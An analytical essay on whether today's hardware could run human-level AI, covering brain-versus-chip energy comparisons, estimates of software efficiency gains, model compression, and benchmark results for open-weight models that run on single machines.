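Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, write that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. That is true, but such a machine can do many jobs at once. Supercomputers also do scientific work with 64-bit numbers, which take much more energy to process. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, performs about 8e10 FLOP per joule, less than a hundredth of the round figure for AI chips.

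Comparisons between data centres and brains need similar care, because a data centre may train models as well as run them, and may serve many people at once. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as four million brains. If all of that power goes to running models for a million people at the same moment, each person's share is 100 watts.

Olin-Ammentorp avoids the problem by comparing energy per token. People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute. At two tokens per word and 20 watts, a brain uses two to six joules per token. He found that language models running on an NVIDIA A10, an older and fairly modest chip, could use a similar amount or less. But he included any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, which can't do a skilled adult's work. The comparison shows that machines can produce text using little energy, but it is little evidence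 of how much energy they need to produce good text.

The human figure depends just as much on what is counted. If we count only the extra 5 percent of power that the brain uses for an active task, a person uses 0.1 to 0.3 joules per token. If we count the whole body, since a brain can't work without one, the figure is 10 to 30 joules. The brain also does much more than produce speech while a person talks, such as keeping the body upright and watching the listener's face.

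For a larger program, the energy used per token depends mainly on how many people share the machine. Suppose the Rubin rack runs a six-terabyte program that reads all its memory for every token. At full power, a single user would get at most 233 tokens a second, at nearly 1,000 joules each. If 100 users shared each pass through memory, the energy per token would fall to about 10 joules. But if the program wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it would still use about 100,000 joules, slightly more than a brain uses in an hour.

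Some much larger estimates come from assuming that AI has to copy the brain in detail. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. According to Chiel and colleagues, the calculation is based on the energy used by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain with biologically realistic circuits. This makes it a reasonable warning about detailed emulation, but it doesn't apply to machines that match the brain's abilities without copying its circuits.

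The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar claim in 2015, writing that a computer with the human mind's capacity would need more than ten terawatts. Sandberg worked backwards from this figure. He estimated that the world's computers at the time used an average of 25 nanojoules per operation, so ten terawatts would power 4e20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. At 1e13 operations per joule, the same computation would take 40 megawatts, and the amount in Carlsmith's central guess would take 100 watts. Sandberg writes that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

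### Chips modelled on the brain

Engineers have tried to copy the features that save the brain energy. In Intel's Loihi 2 chip, simulated neurons communicate by spikes, so synapses that receive no signal need little energy, and memory is next to the circuits that use it. SpiNNcloud, a German company, builds machines in which many small processors simulate neurons and exchange messages without waiting for one another. Chiel and colleagues include a comparison in which the energy use of dense accelerators grows with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's grows in proportion to that number.

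The largest Loihi system, Hala Point, dates from 2024. It has 1,152 chips, simulates up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 1.5e13 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks, nearly three times the Rubin rack's figure. But a human brain has almost 800 times as many synapses as Hala Point, so a system with that many would draw about two megawatts. Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than a brain does. Even if the larger system used that speed to simulate 20 brains in real time, it would draw around 100 kilowatts per brain.

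IBM's NorthPole copies the brain's arrangement of memory but doesn't use spikes. In *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (2023), Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with comparable manufacturing technology. However, like NVIDIA's Groq 3, NorthPole has only a few hundred megabytes of on-chip memory, so a large model needs many chips.

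These results support the idea that much of the brain's advantage comes from its hardware. They therefore count against the view that only software is missing, at least if the goal is to match the brain's 25 watts. Nobody has shown a chip of this kind doing a skilled adult's work at that power.

### Paying for the extra watts

A machine doesn't have to match the brain's power use to match its abilities. Brains evolved when food was scarce and overheating was a danger, and neither applies to a server plugged into the grid. One reader of Cannell's essay compared birds with aeroplanes. Birds are very efficient per calorie, but jet fuel is cheap, and a plane gets from New York to London much faster.

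A machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 to 25 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $2 to $2.50 an hour, far less than a skilled adult's wage. Byrnes made this point in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* and gave it as his reason for not spending time on the dispute about limits. A full Rubin rack would use about $23 of electricity an hour, which is not trivial but is still less than many engineers earn.

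Energy use also depends on the method. Sandberg notes that a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and the brain uses 90,000 joules in that time. A 100-watt computer does it in under a millisecond, using less than a tenth of a joule. Sandberg therefore treats the brain's power use only as proof that a system that efficient can exist.

Cannell accepts that electricity would not stop anyone from running the first human-level machines. He imagines 1,000 minds sharing about 1,000 graphics chips, using roughly one kilowatt per mind. He estimates that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year for each mind, while renting the chips would cost $5,000 to $20,000 with power included, so hardware would be the larger expense.

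His reply is that energy still limits how many such minds the world could run. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. If all of it went to human-level machines, it would support these numbers:

| Power per mind | Electricity per hour at 10 cents per kWh | Minds that the world's electricity could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 W | $0.001 | 350 billion |
| 1 kW | $0.10 | 3.5 billion |
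| 25 kW | $2.50 | 140 million |
| 227 kW (one Rubin rack) | $23 | 15 million |

Cannell says the world could support billions of one-kilowatt minds without dramatically increasing its power production. That seems too optimistic for electricity, since two billion would take more than half of the present supply. He expects better software and brain-like chips to eventually cut the requirement to about ten watts per mind, so even he relies on new hardware to reach very large numbers of minds.

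## How far better software has reduced the hardware needed

A server with two of AMD's 2026 processors takes 1.8 seconds to read six terabytes. A six-terabyte program that has to read all its memory ten times a second would need to shrink about 18-fold to run there. Better software has reduced hardware needs by more than that before. If software efficiency, the capability a program gets from a given amount of hardware, keeps rising as fast as some studies report, a server too weak for one program might be able to run a later one with the same ability.

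Better software can reduce the computation needed to train a model, the computation needed to run it, or the memory needed to hold it. Reducing one doesn't guarantee reducing the others. The claim that existing hardware is enough is mostly about running the model and holding it in memory, because somebody could train it in a data centre and then copy it to a single machine. However, most of the careful measurements are of training.

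### Computation for training

Researchers usually express a saving in training computation as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the computation, the gain is ten. Performance can mean a score on a benchmark (a standard test) or the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made this comparison for image recognition and found that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training computation, a saving of about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, covers pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023,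 for a total saving of 22,000-fold. But Epoch fitted dozens of statistical models to the data and got a wide range of answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the estimate is biased because the developers with the most computation also tend to have the best methods, and that correcting for this could cut it by about a factor of ten.

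Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k describes how much extra computation helps, and b describes the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the computation needed fell by a factor of about six each year.

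That number is fragile because the team had enough data to estimate k for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama and Llama 2 imply savings of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

An even higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates how quickly the least computation anyone has used to reach a given score falls after the first model reaches it. For 2023 to 2025, the median across capability levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic pointed out in the comments that developers tune later models more heavily to benchmarks and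 that test questions leak into training data over time. Many later models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to running.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 study, reports that the error bars on published estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, though he admits his guess might change from day to day. He also finds such high rates suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year they would differ about a million-fold in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suggests that much of the gain comes from better data, and that some methods save more computing power in larger training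 runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second idea by experiment. They took a small transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than twofold. When they included other studies' estimates for better data, mixtures of experts and ways of splitting text into tokens, they could account for a total saving of about 76-fold at small scale, far less than 22,000-fold.

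They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continues up to the scale of 2023 training runs, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale cut it by a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88 percent of it.

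The extrapolation is long, from LSTM experiments that used less than 1e17 FLOP to 2023 training runs that used around 1e22. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that software progress has a single rate. The team estimates that at 1e16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that hardware would gain in a decade under Moore's law.

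The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more computation than the last, efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

Experiments at small scale give similar, modest rates. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, analysed a public competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed target as fast as possible, using fixed data. The results fit a saving of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Some of the tricks probably work only on small models, so savings can also shrink as models get larger.

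For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, so the result is weak evidence about difficult work.

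| Study | What it compares | Saving in training computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Tested methods, extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
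| Patel and Han | Methods and data at 1e19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold, if the two gains multiply |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |

Measuring what software can do with a fixed amount of hardware requires holding the computation constant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 to match the new model, which suggests a saving of about 3.3-fold. But if the company had used only 1e25 FLOP with its 2026 methods, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5e25 to match the result, a saving of 2.5-fold. Davidson expects this correction to be small for companies that compare their methods every few months. It could be much larger for someone who takes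 a rate from the biggest training runs and applies it to models trained with thousands of times less computation.

These averages may also miss a recent change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs lower the loss, as better software does, and Epoch AI reports that developers have increased the computation for training frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the acceleration came from software.

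### Computation for running

Few companies publish how much computation their models use to answer a question, so researchers look at prices instead. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

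Better software explains only part of the fall in prices. Prices fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Chips also got cheaper, and one reader objected that investors may be subsidising the low prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, they tried to isolate the effect of software by looking only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This left a fall of about threefold a year.

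Threefold a year is still fast, but that is the saving per benchmark question. Another reader of Roodman and Bye noted that real work also involves retries and checking, whose cost probably falls more slowly.

### Smaller models

Quantisation saves memory without changing the number of parameters. In *GPTQ*, Elias Frantar and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 16 bits per parameter to four, which cut its size from 350 gigabytes to about 88. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, rose only from 8.34 to 8.37 at four bits, and to 8.68 at three.

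Quantisation does more damage when a model stores a lot of information in its parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, 4-bit storage cut the models' capacity by more than half. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that quantising a model after training does more damage the more data the model was trained on. OPT-175B was trained on little data for its size by later standards, which may be why quantisation did it so little damage.

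Developers can also save memory through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, a Google language model, with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3 percent of the computation Google had used to train BERT. But Google had to train BERT first, so the total was 103 percent of BERT's training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed to copy an ability that a model already has, but not the computation needed to reach that ability for the first time.

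Better training data can also make a model of fixed size more capable, or let it reach the same ability with less training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. He used fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, whereas he says OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens. Gundlach warns that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI trained on the same text many times and FineWeb-Edu may happen to resemble HellaSwag. He suspects that improving the data without adding more of it accounts for a two- to fourfold gain.

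### Ability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to summarise all such improvements in one number. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference series of models would need to perform as well. A model with 4 billion parameters that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of three. The study, by a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, fits the highest density available at time t with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

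ln(density) = At + B

According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group fitted A and B to 29 open base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. Later citations give 3.5 months. At that rate, developers need about one-eleventh as many parameters each year for the same performance. The group expected the trend to last for a considerable period. It relied on widely used benchmarks because, it acknowledged, nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability.

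The measured improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether small models are also getting better at remembering facts. Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as what year a little-known bridge opened. A model can't work out such a date by reasoning, so it has to store it. Li then compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

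At a fixed number of parameters, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge followed the densing law. Existing benchmarks show the same split. At fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two points a month, while scores on SimpleQA, which tests facts, rose by 0.03, though the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models.

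Li's questions may exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Li dropped any question that a weaker model in a reference set answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, so the remaining questions follow the reference models' ranking more closely. Models that refuse to answer when unsure also appear to know less than they do. But the result agrees with the experiments on storage capacity, in which a parameter held only 2 to 3.6 bits. A model that learns a better way to reason can use it on many problems, but it can't work out one bridge's opening date from another's.

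### Shrinking a server-sized model

The largest open-weight model in Li's sample has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight Rubin accelerators. If ability per parameter keeps doubling every 3.5 months, it will double 6.9 times in two years, and a model with the same benchmark scores would need 116 times fewer parameters. That model would take up 14 gigabytes, fit on the graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC, and be able to produce about 70 tokens a second.

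The saving may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a total saving of 155-fold for training runs of about 1e18 FLOP, against 3,360-fold for runs of about 1e22. Measured in doublings, the saving for the small runs was 62 percent as large. If ability per parameter in small models also improves 62 percent as fast, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model shrinks only 19-fold in two years, to 83 gigabytes. This adjustment is rough because scale in those experiments means training computation, and a developer can use a great deal of computation to train a small model.

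Benchmark scores may also overstate small models' abilities. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the most advanced models lost little. Nobody knows how much of the densing law comes from this kind of overfitting. If it accounts for half the doublings, the model would shrink 11-fold in two years.

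| Assumption | Saving in two years | Memory at one byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Density doubles every 3.5 months | 116-fold | 14 GB |
| Small models gain 62 percent as many doublings | 19-fold | 83 GB |
| Half the doublings come from overfitting | 11-fold | 149 GB |
| Both corrections apply | 4.4-fold | 366 GB |
| The model must keep its rare facts | Close to none | About 1,600 GB |

For rare facts, the memory needed falls only about 3.4-fold, to 470 gigabytes, even at the top of Li's uncertainty range. A 14-billion-parameter model would score roughly 30 percentage points lower than the original on Li's questions.

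That loss matters less for human-level ability than it might seem, since hardly any skilled adult knows when an obscure bridge opened. At two bits per parameter, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model can store 400 gigabytes of knowledge, four times Byrnes's upper limit for one person. A program could also keep rare facts on a disk and look them up, as people do. However, matching skilled adults across the range of intellectual work requires the knowledge of lawyers, chemists and many other specialists. A program that has to look up all of it would be slower, and it might fail to identify which fact to look up.

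In this example, the computation needed to run the model falls much less than the memory. If the original is a mixture of experts that uses the same share of its parameters as Kimi K2, it uses about 51 billion parameters for each token, while an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model uses all 14 billion. The smaller model would then need 116 times less memory but only about 3.7 times less arithmetic per token.

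### Which savings combine

Multiplying the savings together (116-fold from higher density, another twofold from 4-bit parameters, and so on) would probably overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues tested this for training methods, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold. Higher density and quantisation probably overlap as well, because a model that uses its parameters more fully has fewer bits to spare.

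Other techniques move the cost from one resource to another:

- Mixtures of experts save about twofold in training computation, by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, but they save no memory. Li found that a model's factual knowledge follows its total number of parameters more closely than the number it uses per token.
- Training a small model for longer saves memory and running costs. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the amount that would have made the best use of its training computation.
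- Reasoning before answering can replace training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, but these models cost considerably more to run. Reasoning also helps little with facts, since it raised accuracy on Li's questions by only about two points on average.

A single server has much less memory and bandwidth than a data centre, so the methods that suit it best are long training and distillation. These use a data centre's computation to make a model that the server can run.

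Distilled students may do badly on unfamiliar tasks, which matters for human-level ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human judges rated the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, this training closed little or none of the gap between the small models and ChatGPT. Developers have since learned to distil much better, partly by using far more examples and the teacher's written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what the best small models can do now. It does show that a student can match its teacher on familiar questions but fall well short on others, which a fixed benchmark might not reveal.

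All these rates also measure how quickly the hardware needed for an ability shrinks after some program has it. They fit Byrnes's assumption that people would spend a few years making a human-level program efficient, but they don't indicate how large the first such program will be. Suppose it fills the memory of 100 Rubin racks. Fitting it into a server with eight Rubin accelerators would require a 900-fold reduction in memory, or nearly ten halvings. That would take just under three years at the full densing rate, or about nine years with both corrections from the table, if the reductions could continue that long.

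## What AI models running on a single machine can do

The most direct evidence of what existing hardware can do is what the best programs already do on it. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, six terabytes holds 12 trillion parameters, and no published open-weight model is close to that size. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Open-Weight Model Comparison"), a 17 November 2026 ranking by an independent testing company, covers eleven open-weight models with about 8.4 trillion parameters in total. At 4 bits per parameter, all eleven would fit on one six-terabyte server with 1.8 terabytes to spare.

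The size of the strongest closed models, which companies sell access to but don't publish, is harder to determine. In a 2025 dataset, Epoch AI gave a parameter count for only one leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. Its 1.8 trillion parameters would take up 0.9 terabytes. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would fit into six terabytes, so the evidence about single machines has to come mostly from open-weight models.

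### The best model for each machine

Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, is the strongest model on that ranking that fits on a gaming computer. It has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. A common compressed version is a 17-gigabyte file, small enough for the 24-gigabyte graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC. Compression seems to reduce its performance only slightly. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a developer reported that a mostly 4-bit version scored 82.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.5 percent for the original.

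In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running the 17-gigabyte file at 15 to 30 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop machine with a 240-watt power supply. His usual test is to ask for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. At the default setting this took 21 minutes, because the model produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the 3,223 tokens of the drawing. With reasoning turned off it took just over two minutes, but the bicycle's frame was the wrong shape and the pelican's feet missed the pedal.

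The same laptop can hold a larger mixture-of-experts model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters and uses only 6 billion of them per token. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 90 gigabytes. The model scores 320 on the company's Progress Index, one point below a trillion-parameter model from Xiaomi. The highest score for an open-weight model is 341.

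Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which achieved that score, needs an accelerator server. Like its predecessor, Kimi K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and it uses 104 billion of them per token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company trained the earlier model to work with 4-bit parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. Dell lists Kimi K3 for a server with NVIDIA's B300 accelerators. Eight B300s have 2.1 terabytes of memory in total, and a server with eight draws about 14 kilowatts. An even smaller version of the model, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores the parameters of the model's experts at 2.5 bits each and runs on one server with eight H200 chips, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2024.

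A server with six terabytes of ordinary RAM would have room for a larger model, but it would also run Kimi K3.1 Pro because no open-weight model is stronger. Two of AMD's 2026 processors could read the 52 gigabytes the model needs for each token at most about 60 times a second.

| Machine | Model | Parameters (used per token) | Memory | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small desktop or laptop | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion (all) | 17 GB | 15 to 30 | Up to 240 W for the DGX Spark |
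| Laptop with 128 GB | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion (6 billion) | 90 GB | 74 when hosted online | Not measured |
| Server with eight B300 accelerators | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1.4 TB | 31 when hosted online | 14 kW |
| Server with 6 TB of RAM | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1.4 TB | At most 60 (calculated) | 1.2 kW for the processors alone |

The hosted speeds are for online services that share their machines among many users, so someone with a whole server might get a different speed.

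### How they score

Moonshot AI and Qwen publish their own figures for how their models score on tests that other developers also use. Most of the scores for closed models come from Moonshot AI's comparison.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 89.2 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | About 65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 30.8 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
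| CritPt (physics reasoning) | – | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | – |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | – | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 29.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 83.0 | About 72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming tools) | 73.0 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | – |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 42.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | – |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 33.4 | 54.3 | 57.4 | 45.4 | – |

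Wherever the table has a human figure, a model on one machine beats it, but the human figures are rough. The 65 percent for science comes from David Rein and colleagues' *GPQA* (2023), in which people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject answered a larger set of questions. The figure for computer use comes from students who took the original 2024 version of OSWorld, before its developers corrected the tasks. The 29.2 percent for web searches comes from The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, and the human testers could give up on a question after two hours. None of these figures shows how well a skilled adult would do with a week and a good reason to do well.

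The smaller model comes closest to Kimi K3 on short questions with definite answers. It trails by about four points on GPQA Diamond but by 25 points on DeepSWE, even after improving on its predecessor's DeepSWE score of only 13.3.

Such gaps are wider on harder tests. In August 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, one point above GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis later moved to a harder set of tests. On the November version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, GLM-5.2's successor 32 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 that month. Tunguz attributed the August result to small models reasoning their way to answers that large ones can recall. This fits Li's finding that models of a given size have hardly improved at remembering obscure facts.

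Moonshot AI's own results put Kimi K3.1 Pro much closer to the closed models than this index does. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that in the company's tests the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of the programming test, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools it scored 70 percent, ahead of all three closed models in the company's comparison. The independent index is the better guide to the overall gap, because developers tend to publicise the tests on which their models do well.

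Kimi K3 scored 56 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and a few months later its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 14 points higher. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot AI says it used significantly more computation in the later stages of training. The number of parameters did not change, so a server that can run K3 can also run K3.1 Pro.

### How long single machines take to catch up

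Epoch AI measured this lag for consumer hardware in August 2025. It found that models small enough to run on one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

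Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research up to the end of October 2026, includes no later figure for consumer hardware than this one. Qwen3.8 27B suggests that the range still holds, at least on benchmarks. It came out six months after Claude Opus 4.6 and, on Qwen's figures, scores slightly lower in science and on Terminal-Bench but higher at using a computer, by 84.3 percent to 72.7. Willison thinks the model would have competed with the best closed models of a year earlier.

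Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. This comparison included open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. The lag varies by subject. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable, because closed models have been improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model available that month scored 60.

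### Doing a whole job

A human-level machine has to do complete pieces of work, not just answer questions, and even the best closed models fall short of this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but they are the ordinary intellectual work that the definition of human-level covers.

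The Remote Labor Index uses a wider range of paid projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The best result when the index began was 2.5 percent, so the top rate had risen about sixfold, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 on many tests of office and software work, so it is unlikely that it would do much better on this index.

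In some specialist work, a model that fits on one server already does what few adults can. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 380 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so one accelerator server could hold several copies.

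Performance on long, unsupervised projects is harder to judge. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software tasks, Kimi K3 scored 42 percent in Moonshot AI's evaluation, compared with 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Fable 5. Moonshot notes that Fable 5 fell back on another model for 35 percent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. A user on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reported that a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, worked for 24 hours on a single RTX 5090, installing software and writing a spreadsheet application without help. This is one user's account of a single success, and there is no record of how often similar attempts fail.

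#### Unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the GPT-6 Astra model scored 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that an AI can learn a new task of this kind as quickly as people.

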